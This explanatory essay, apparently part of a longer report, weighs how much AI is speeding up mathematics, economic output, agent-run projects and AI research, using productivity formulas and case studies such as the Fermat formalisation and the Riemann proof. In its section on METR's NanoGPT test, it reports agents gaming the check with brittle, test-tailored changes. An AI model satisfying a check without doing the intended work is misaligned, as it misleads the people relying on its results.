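Mathematics has sped up more visibly than any laboratory science, but many leading mathematicians doubt that solved problems are a good measure of its progress. On September 11, 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) also posted on his blog. They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but objected that AI companies treat famous problems as a competition. For mathematicians, they wrote, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

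The medallists agreed that AI can improve and speed up research, according to Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026). But they warned that a flood of results, some true and some false, makes it harder to check each one, recognise new methods and connect them with earlier work. Tao went further in an October lecture, calling the "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" harmful to mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

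Software has a similar gap between output and value, with far more new code than new releases. In mathematics, solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for value because it usually required new ideas that mathematicians could use elsewhere. If AI supplies an answer that nobody understands, the list of open problems gets shorter but mathematicians may have little to build on. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, was delighted to see the Riemann hypothesis settled but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof, which nobody yet fully understands, came from AI.

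Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that answers can't be separated from understanding, even for people outside mathematics, because people who don't understand a subject can't work out which questions to ask. On this view, understanding is part of what makes a result usable.

That would change what it takes to satisfy Proposition B. If a mathematical result is finished only when people understand it, no system can complete the whole workflow without them. The time mathematicians need to read and absorb new proofs would limit the pace, however quickly AI produced them. AI could help by finding shorter proofs and explaining them well, but mathematics could become a hundred times faster only if people also learned it far faster than they do now.

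Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks this standard is too strict. In one of the *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that ideas about what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, have changed before. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs in the same way, with each person understanding only a part.

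## What do these gains add up to across the economy?

Software, AI research and mathematics are small parts of the economy. Most people do other jobs, in offices, shops, hospitals and factories or on building sites. To estimate how much more a country can produce with AI, economists have to work out how much of the country's work AI affects and how much AI saves on each task.

### From savings on tasks to total output

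Economists usually add up such savings with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes:

gain in total output ≈ share of costs affected × proportional saving

If AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 5%, and those tasks make up 10% of all costs, the economy can produce about 0.5% more with the same resources. The elasticity of substitution, σ, hardly matters when the changes are this small.

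It matters more when AI makes a task several times faster. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task took, and how long a professional would have needed without AI. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes, and Claude cut the time by about 80%, which makes the work five times faster. They then matched the conversations to a standard list of the tasks in each occupation and weighted each task by the wages that employers pay for it. By METR's account, people regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted this way, so the gain is:

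0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

METR gives the total gain in labour productivity as roughly 17%. Spread over ten years, that is Anthropic's headline figure of an extra 1.8% a year, which would double the recent growth rate. Tamkin and McCrory do not offer it as a forecast. They assumed that everyone would adopt AI within ten years, but that the models would never improve.

Multiplying 11% by the 80% saving would give only 8.8%. Using the logarithm doubles the result because the logarithm corresponds to σ = 1, where people do more of a task as it gets faster and keep spending the same share of their time on it. With the full constant-elasticity formula, the same inputs give a gain of 10% at σ = 0, 13% at σ = 0.5 and 19% at σ = 1.

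So a fivefold speed-up in a ninth of all work raises output by less than a fifth. For output per worker to double, AI would have to make between 43% and 63% of all work five times faster (43% at σ = 1, 63% at σ = 0). The higher figure is about the share of US workers in management, professional, sales or office jobs.

METR thinks even 17% is probably too high, because the task categories are broad. One covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. Someone might use Claude to write a memo five times faster and still prepare the financial statements by hand, but Tamkin and McCrory apply the fivefold gain to the whole category. People also shift towards the kinds of memo that AI has made faster to write, so the total time they spend on documents may not change, even though most of their old work is no faster. If the fivefold gain applied to only a fifth of the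 old work in each category, the formula would give 3.5%.

Claude's estimates also leave out the time people spend checking and correcting its work after the conversation ends. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, such as 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and sometimes none.

### Why one estimate is 16 times another

Acemoglu (2024) used the same theorem in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* and concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. Tamkin and McCrory's estimate is 1.1% a year, or about 11% over ten years.

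Acemoglu started from an earlier study's ratings of what AI can do, which imply that it could affect 20% of US work, weighted by wages. He assumed that using AI would be profitable for 23% of that work, which leaves 4.6% of the total. Two trials had found an average saving of 27% in labour costs. Since labour is only part of the cost of production, he reduced this to 14.4% of all costs:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

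Tamkin and McCrory count fewer tasks as within AI's reach than Acemoglu does, but assume that people will use AI for all of them. Together, these two differences make their result about 2.4 times as high as Acemoglu's. Their larger saving per task multiplies the gap by three, and the logarithm multiplies it by another two. A small difference in how they treat labour costs accounts for the rest.

Neither set of inputs is very reliable. Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision, which may be a poor guide to chatbots that any office can subscribe to, and his trials tested models from 2023 or earlier. But he thinks 0.66% could be too high, because those trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Allowing for harder tasks lowered his limit to 0.53%. When he instead included the much larger gain from Peng and colleagues' web server trial, the result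 was still only about 0.9%.

### Newer estimates

Anthropic lowered its own estimate in January 2026, in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* by Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues. According to *AI Economics* (2026), adjusting for tasks at which Claude fails and for bottlenecks elsewhere reduces the estimate from 1.8 to between 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points a year. METR points out that the new estimate still assumes the same speed-up for everything in a category.

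Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute co-written by McCrory. Based on trials and data from leading firms, they assume that AI currently makes a task about 1.35 to 1.57 times as productive, not five times. They then work out three scenarios for the start of 2030 but don't assign them probabilities.

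| | Acemoglu, ten years | Tamkin and McCrory, ten years | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 11% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 23% | 100% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving each time | 27% | 80% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.66% | About 11% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

The gains in the modest scenario are almost the same as in Acemoglu's estimate, but arrive sooner. Total output rises by more than productivity, because companies also invest in more computers and other equipment. In the modest scenario, output is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, compared with 8.3% in the substantial scenario and 32.4% in the extreme one. By then, the economy in the extreme scenario is growing by 15.4% a year, more than three times as fast as the United States grew at the peak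 of the 1990s dot-com boom. Nearly one in five workers from cognitive occupations is unemployed in that scenario.

Korinek and colleagues' formula for productivity is:

labour's share of income × share of work AI can affect × share done with AI × gain each time

This result is the same whether AI helps a worker or does the task alone. Taking people out raises productivity only if it makes the saving larger or lets companies use AI for more of their work. That could easily happen, since a company can run many copies of an unaided system at any hour. But on this account, Proposition B depends on how much cheaper work becomes without people.

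### What if some work became free?

Hulten's theorem is a poor guide when the cost of a task falls almost to zero. Jones and Tonetti therefore consider an extreme case in which AI does some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changes. If those tasks make up a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Tasks are then poor substitutes for one another, so any one of them can hold back total output. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and an infinite supply of it would raise output by only about 1%. They also suppose that cognitive work accounts for half of all pay, or a third of the economy. An infinite supply of that work would raise output by about 19% (they give 18%).

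These figures are so low partly because the calculation holds the output of every other task fixed, which assumes that the accountants and managers whose work AI has taken over do no other work. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already there, the exponent would rise to 1/(1−σ), the same as in the ceiling for one person who can reallocate time.

| Share of the economy that becomes free (σ = 0.3) | Output if freed workers and machines stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
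|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| 33% | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |

The last row is a problem for Proposition B. People would still do 5% of what the economy now pays for, and that work couldn't be done without them, but output could rise by nearly two orders of magnitude. This is an upper limit, because no machine is infinitely productive and many accountants would do poorly as electricians or nurses. But it shows that how easily people can change jobs may matter as much as what AI can do.

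Jones and Tonetti offer some evidence for a low σ. Computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing has become vastly cheaper. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies should have spent a growing share of their money on it as its price fell. The rise in computers' share of capital up to 2000, which Nordhaus recorded, may therefore be a poor guide to the decades since.

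In their full model, workers can move between tasks and AI gradually takes over more of them, in research as well as production. The result depends on how fast machines improve:

- **As in US business since 1950.** Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth (another draft gave 19%). For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether AI can eventually do everything or people must always do 3% of tasks.
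- **As in the computer industry.** Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

The historical evidence behind the first case is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks machines had taken over in each period. From its answers, they estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

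Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links that hold it back. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because its author thinks automation will come much sooner. So people can agree about weak links and still disagree by a factor of ten about growth in the 2040s.

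### Is it better to automate research or everything else?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research and development (R&D) contributes less to growth than people suppose. It concludes that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis are probably wrong to expect much of AI's benefit to come from faster science.

Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Privately funded R&D contributed 0.2 percentage points of this, according to official figures, and Epoch estimates that public R&D added about the same amount. Together they account for roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

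Epoch also finds that a 10% increase in labour raises output by about 6%, roughly five times the effect of a 10% increase in R&D. Companies therefore have more to gain from automating ordinary work than from automating R&D. They also keep little of the benefit from their own research, since other companies can copy the results.

Epoch acknowledges that these figures may understate R&D's contribution, because its benefits spread so widely that they are hard to trace. But Epoch calculates that even if all growth in total factor productivity came from R&D, output would respond about half as strongly to R&D as to labour.

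Epoch also expects broad automation to come before fully automated science. It looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too.

That order looks less likely for some fields than it did when Epoch wrote. By autumn 2026, AI had helped settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics and was writing most of Anthropic's code, even though Korinek and colleagues' starting values imply that it was doing only about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. But mathematics and software don't need laboratories, so Epoch could still be right about medicine.

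The case for putting research first is that its effects compound, as they do in Agrawal and colleagues' model of growth. If AI doubled the pace of research, it would add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, on Epoch's figures. After ten years, output would be only 4% higher than without the speedup. The gain from research would take about 40 years to match a one-off gain of 17% from AI in offices, but would remain larger from then on.

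However, this assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues allow for that with an exponent of 0.35, based on the historical record:

long-run gain in the stock of ideas = (gain in research input)^0.35

Doubling research would then eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 27%, and a hundredfold increase would raise it about fivefold. With a hundred times the research, new ideas would at first arrive a hundred times faster, but the pace would fall as the easier discoveries ran out. A hundredfold increase in research could therefore leave people only about five times richer.

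The effect is also slow. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher by 2030, while total output is 32% higher. The 0.6% figure may be too low. In their model, research gets more resources only because the whole economy grows, so AI cannot speed up science more than everything else. New ideas also don't help machines take over more tasks, although in other models that feedback can make growth explosive. Korinek and colleagues call their research figures a likely lower bound.

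Epoch has the stronger case about output over the next five years. Over several decades, the answer depends mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and whether discoveries lead to further automation.

### Can anyone see the gains in the statistics yet?

In early 2026, economists disagreed about whether the same US figures showed an effect from AI. Fortune (2026) reported in February that official statisticians had cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million added in 2024. Since output had kept growing, Erik Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that each worker was producing more and that AI's effect was finally visible. Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms.

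In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first found no effect of AI in the national figures, but he changed his mind in March after a large upward revision to them. In May, Cunningham and Whitfill still described growth in output and total factor productivity as modest. Korinek and colleagues wrote in September that the effects on the labour market had been fairly muted, even though people were using AI much more.

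A one-year jump in output per worker is weak evidence about AI. Productivity varies from year to year, statisticians revise the figures, and companies may hire fewer people for many reasons besides AI.

The effect may also still be too small to see. Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of work and that people used it for a tenth of that. With a gain of 0.35 in logarithms, or about 1.4 times, the formula gives:

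0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 ≈ 0.003

After roughly two years, total factor productivity would be about 0.3% higher than without AI, compared with normal growth of 2% over the same period. Nobody could reliably detect such a small difference, even if many individual workers had become twice as productive.

Some gains may never appear in official output figures. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that workers who feel two to ten times more productive may be saving a lot of time on low-value tasks, such as making charts that nobody made before. Those figures also leave out most of what people do with AI at home.

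Other gains may take time to appear. In what economists call a J-curve, companies first spend money and effort on reorganising their work, and the extra output comes later. Slok thinks this might explain the missing effect, but might not. Data from 2026 can't be used to tell whether it does, because Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios differ by only a few tenths of a per cent of output before the middle of that year, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

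## What happens when AI carries out a whole project?

National statistics average over millions of jobs in which people still do most of the work, so projects in which agents did nearly all the steps are a better test of Proposition B. The table lists five such projects, all from Anthropic or its staff.

| Project | Time or cost | Human comparison | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problem in AI safety | 800 agent-hours, about $18,000 | Two researchers closed 23% of a performance gap in about a week, agents 97% | Chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule |
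| 800 fixes for one class of errors | April 2026 | Four years of work, by the supervising engineer's estimate | Supervised |
| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | 11 days | Years | Supplied a platform for coordinating the agents and gave occasional instructions |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 28.7 hours | Years | Supplied an outline, definitions and some results from earlier work |
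| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | About six weeks | Open since 1859 | One mathematician steered |

### Research with the method left open

The safety project is the closest to ordinary research. In Anthropic's June essay, AI agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with other agents. Performance was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap, and the agents closed 97%.

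The agents did much better than the researchers, but it is hard to say how much faster they were. At $150 an hour, the researchers' 80 hours would cost $12,000. If the researchers had kept up the same pace, they would have closed 97% of the gap in just over four weeks, for about $50,000, which would make the agents only 2.8 times cheaper. But the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close, so the true figure could be much higher.

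The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If a workflow ends with a checked and usable result, this one was incomplete.

Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

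That doesn't make Claude 13 times as productive as the researcher. If every doubling of speed took a person equally long, a 52-fold gain would take between 11 and 23 hours. But it could take far longer. METR (2026) estimates that people spent about 1,650 hours on a 33-fold speedup of NanoGPT, the small language model in its survey of algorithms.

The 800 fixes would have taken four years by hand, which is about 8,000 hours, or ten hours per fix. For a hundredfold gain, the engineer could spend at most 80 hours on the whole job, or six minutes per fix. If each fix needed half an hour of review, the gain could be at most twentyfold.

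Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project with a clearer cost. For $20,000, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a processor can run. It can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. At $150 an hour, the same money would buy 133 hours of a programmer's time. Even if a programmer could do the same job in a fifth of the lines, they would have to write 150 lines of working code an hour to match that cost. The agents were probably cheaper by an order of magnitude or more, although people already understand this kind of program well.

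### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The clearest gain of two orders of magnitude comes from checking an existing proof. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. For a computer to check it, someone had to rewrite it in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. This is slow work because mathematicians skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of earlier results, while a Lean proof must include every step.

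Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community effort to do this in 2024, and mathematicians expected it to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents finished in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. If people would have needed even three years, the agents were about a hundred times faster. They produced about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text in which AI companies measure usage. Those tokens would cost $60,000 for every $10 charged per million output tokens.

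People contributed little mathematics, but they solved a problem that had stopped the agents. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. According to DAPLab (2026), a lab at Columbia University, the agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng of Anthropic and Columbia had built with three colleagues. Prove2Me maps which theorems depend on which others, so agents can see what to prove next, and it helps them find and reuse earlier results. Peng also occasionally told the agents which parts to prioritise.

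In a second run, the agents worked without the platform. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how one agent led 999 others with almost no human intervention. Within ten minutes, the lead agent had set up a shared database to assign tasks and record finished work. After 27 minutes, the team had proved three of its 60 statements. The lead agent then set aside 47 that looked too hard and assigned almost everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes.

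The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at less than 1%. About 750 agents split it into 2,418 smaller tasks, up to ten levels deep, and completed it after 28.4 hours. Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

The second run was about nine times as fast as the first and used a third as many output tokens. However, the agents started with much of the planning done. Anthropic gave them the 60 statements, a short outline of the classical approach, the necessary definitions and 47 results from earlier work. Still, between the start and the finish, they worked with almost no help.

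The start-up Axiom Math took a similar approach to the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra, geometry and number theory. The company's agents translated it into about 16 million lines of Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that staff imposed a loose hierarchy and the agents found many of their own tasks. At first, though, one of the company's Lean experts had to teach the agents what good work looks like.

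### How much did a mathematician steer the Riemann proof?

Finding a new proof is a harder test than checking an old one. METR describes an attempt in which Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the work, and two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined what was new and how it related to earlier research.

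The proof that Alpöge released in November took him and Claude about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Alpöge says, in an account quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he had the idea of combining two quite different methods that worked in a simplified version of the problem. He guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

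Few people could have guided Claude as well as Alpöge did. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton and said after graduating from Harvard that he dreamed of solving this problem. But the failure of the earlier attempt doesn't prove that his guidance was necessary. He may have used a better model than the earlier attempt did, and his timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on October 6.

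The proof is an awkward case for Proposition B, because a person directed the work and the gain may still have been enormous. If mathematicians without AI would have needed more than about eleven and a half years, which is a hundred times the six weeks that Alpöge and Claude took, then the speed-up on this problem was at least a hundredfold. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in about 2035, and they were presumably allowing for help from AI.

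Masullo's rival proof could make the gain much smaller, but he says it is far from ready. I think a hundredfold gain is plausible in this case. A single result like this would not refute Proposition B, which is about sustained progress, but it would make it harder to argue that gains this large are impossible whenever humans steer the work.

### Why does cheap checking matter so much?

The largest gains come from projects with a fixed goal, a quick automatic check and no physical steps to wait for. A fixed goal means agents don't have to ask people what to do next. Quick checks matter because agents often fail, and without physical delays they can try again within minutes.

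Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at the edge of their ability, where they succeed half the time, for about 3% of what a person would cost. Suppose that this is the price of one attempt and that every attempt has an even chance of success. A success then takes two attempts on average. If each attempt also needs a check that costs a share c of doing the job by hand, the average cost of a success, as a share of the human cost, is:

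2 × (0.03 + c)

| Cost of one check, as a share of doing the job by hand | How many times cheaper the agent is |
|---|---|
| Free | 17 |
| 1% | 12.5 |
| 5% | 6.3 |
| 20% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.9 |

The same agent can therefore be 17 times cheaper than a person or slightly more expensive, depending only on how hard its work is to check. The gain is two times if checking costs 22% as much as the original job, and five times if it costs 7% as much. The modest gains in Proposition A could come from expensive checking even if the AI were very cheap.

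Lean makes proofs easy to check, and its checks are very hard to fool. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel tests each step against basic logical rules. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Automatic checking also makes it easier for a thousand agents to work together, because each can build on a theorem that another has just proved without reading the proof.

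However, Lean can't check whether a theorem's formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. For Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, Lean's main library already contained an agreed statement, so software could compare it with the one that was proved. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and OpenAI's proof that the theory is mathematically sound needed more human work. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked whether about a million lines of Lean described the right problem. They announced their approval 15 days after OpenAI announced the proof, and said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language.

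### Do people still set the pace?

People chose the goal in all of these projects, but choosing it took very little of the total time. Mathematicians had spent decades or centuries deciding that Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis were worth their attention, so Sumner could pass one of them on in a short request. Few fields have so many important problems already stated precisely. Once agents have worked through the ones within their reach, finding good new questions could take much more of the time.

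Judging the results can also be slow. The Yang–Mills committee spent two weeks on it. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that he will very likely be satisfied with the Riemann proof because it passed a computer check, but that he still has to do the work of understanding it.

Anthropic expects a similar problem in its own research. If people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, their reviews will limit how fast AI develops. Yet Anthropic also describes a possible future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, while people still set research directions and judge results. Such a future would contradict Proposition B, because productivity would rise 100 to 1,000 times with people still in the workflow.

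Anthropic has not measured gains on that scale, which would leave people very little time for judgement. A hundredfold gain allows 24 minutes a week, and a thousandfold gain would allow less than two and a half. People could work within that limit only by setting broad goals and relying on automatic checks for nearly everything else, so the system would be working with almost no human help.

### How much does selective reporting inflate the picture?

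AI companies choose which projects to announce, and success stories help them sell their models. METR warns that reports of AI improving algorithms are biased towards successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them.

Suppose a company gives agents 100 problems, each of which would take a researcher 50 weeks. The agents spend one week on each and solve five. If the company announces only the five solutions, the agents seem 50 times as fast as the researcher. But they spent 100 weeks in total to solve five problems that would have taken the researcher 250 weeks, so each week of agent time was worth only 2.5 weeks of the researcher's. The company may not mind if agents are cheap to run, and because they can work in parallel, the solutions could still arrive within a week.

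People can also play a larger part than an announcement suggests. METR points out that a very simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. In Anthropic's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, a non-mathematician supplied the prompt, but specialists examined the result.

Selection can't explain the most famous successes, though. Buzzard had started work on Fermat's Last Theorem before Claude could contribute, and people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test for AI long before a model passed it. According to Understanding AI, expert forecasters had put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026 at 10%. These results show that agents can make very large gains on some hard problems, but not how often they would do so on a random sample of problems.

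### When does an agent cost more than a person?

METR tested what agents achieve when people have already found the easy improvements. It gave six models the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and reported all the results. The goal never changes, a computer measures the result, and each training run takes less than two minutes. If those conditions were enough for gains of orders of magnitude, the agents should have done very well.

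METR summarised the results with a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. Below the horizon the agent achieves more for the money, and above it the person does. In a companion note, METR (2026) defines it as:

expenditure horizon = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

Here x is the budget, including the cost of experiments, and s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the results the agent and the person achieve with it. "Sup" means the horizon is the upper end of the range of budgets at which the agent does at least as well as the person.

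Suppose people can make a program faster for $2,500 for every 1%. An agent gets the first 1% for $500 but reaches only 1.2% after spending $3,000. People would also get 1.2% for $3,000, so the horizon is $3,000. But a sensible company would stop the agent much earlier, because the saving compared with hiring people falls from $2,000 when the agent has spent $500 to nothing when it has spent $3,000.

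Running the agent again may not help, even though the first run was cheap. As in the apple-picking model, the first run may already have found all the improvements the agent can find, whereas people can keep finding new ones.

METR estimated the human effort from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. These suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that fail. The agents started from a record set in March 2026, and each could spend up to about $10,000 over five days.

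The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR timed their programs again. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The table gives their expenditure horizons under three assumptions about what people would cost.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
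| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizons are very uncertain, but METR's central estimates are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that had gone into the contest. Even some of the real gains were not usable. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He praised one of GPT-5.5's ideas but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs". The agents also made brittle changes tailored to the exact test, such as stopping the training as soon as the model first reached the target score. An automatic check is much less useful if agents can satisfy it without doing what people want.

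Different starting points probably explain much of why agents gained so little here when Claude made Anthropic's test code 52 times as fast. The agents started after 78 records in the NanoGPT contest, some of which already included work by AI, whereas Anthropic's test begins with code that a skilled person can make four times as fast within a day. Early in the contest, people mostly brought in known techniques, and each 1% improvement cost about $200. Later improvements cost more than 12 times as much.

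METR's results also date quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and even newer models have since come out. METR did not test people and agents working together, who might do better than either alone.

The agents had run out of good ideas rather than money, so cheaper AI would not have changed the result much. Experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a more efficient set-up would have saved a lot of money without making the final program much faster.

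The price of AI could limit its use on longer tasks. Ord warns that the cost of running the best agents may grow faster than the length of the tasks they can do, which would make them less competitive with people over time. Redwood Research disagrees. It estimates that agents cost 3% as much as people, and this share has not risen as models have improved. If Redwood is right, companies can afford to run agents on longer tasks, but they still have to pay for failed attempts and for checking.

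If agents do better than people at every budget, there is no expenditure horizon, and METR suggests comparing what each would spend to reach the same result. By many definitions, AI research would be automated once agents did better at every budget on all the work at the frontier. Formal proof may already be close to this. In the second Fermat run, hundreds of extra agents were still useful on the hardest theorem, and there is no sign of a budget at which people would have finished sooner.

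## Would research run entirely by AI advance orders of magnitude faster?

The agents in the second Fermat run needed only computers and an existing proof. Most research also needs new ideas, and AI research needs expensive experiments to test them. If people left the process entirely, progress might be a thousand times faster or only three. Economists have studied this question mainly for AI research, where every improvement also produces better researchers.

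### When does progress keep speeding up?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why it might not. They distinguish four ideas that people often confuse:

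- **Feedback loop:** what a system produces today helps it produce more tomorrow. Almost every technology has one. Better chips, for example, help engineers design chips.
- **Automatability of research:** AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people.
- **Self-sustaining acceleration:** AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds more researchers, training compute or other outside inputs.
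- **Intelligence explosion:** AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time.

Research could be fully automatable without any self-sustaining acceleration. In the basic model, better algorithms (A) make AI more capable (C), and more capable AI finds further improvements to the algorithms at a faster rate (Ȧ). The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if:

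ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term measures how existing algorithms affect the search for new ones, with researchers and AI held constant. It is usually below one because ideas get harder to find. The second term multiplies the two links that run through AI. If the two terms add up to exactly one, algorithms that are 1% better bring 1% more improvement per year, so the growth rate stays the same.

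Suppose the first term is 0.2, and each 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 2% more capable. If AI that is 1% more capable finds improvements 0.5% faster, the total is 0.2 + (0.5 × 2) = 1.2. If it finds them only 0.3% faster, the total is 0.8. The table shows how long each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes when the first takes eight months.

| | Total of 0.8 | Total of 1 | Total of 1.2 |
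|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 14 months | 8 months | 4.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 28 months | 8 months | 2.3 months |
| All ten doublings | 161 months | 80 months | 46 months |

Research could be fully automated in every column. Automation removes people from the research process, but it doesn't determine how much a better AI researcher speeds up the next discovery.

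Even above the threshold, progress can take years to speed up by an order of magnitude. With a total of 1.2, ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient but progress only four times as fast. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 doublings, which take more than four and a half years. In theory, efficiency then becomes infinite within another six months or so, but real algorithms would reach some limit first.

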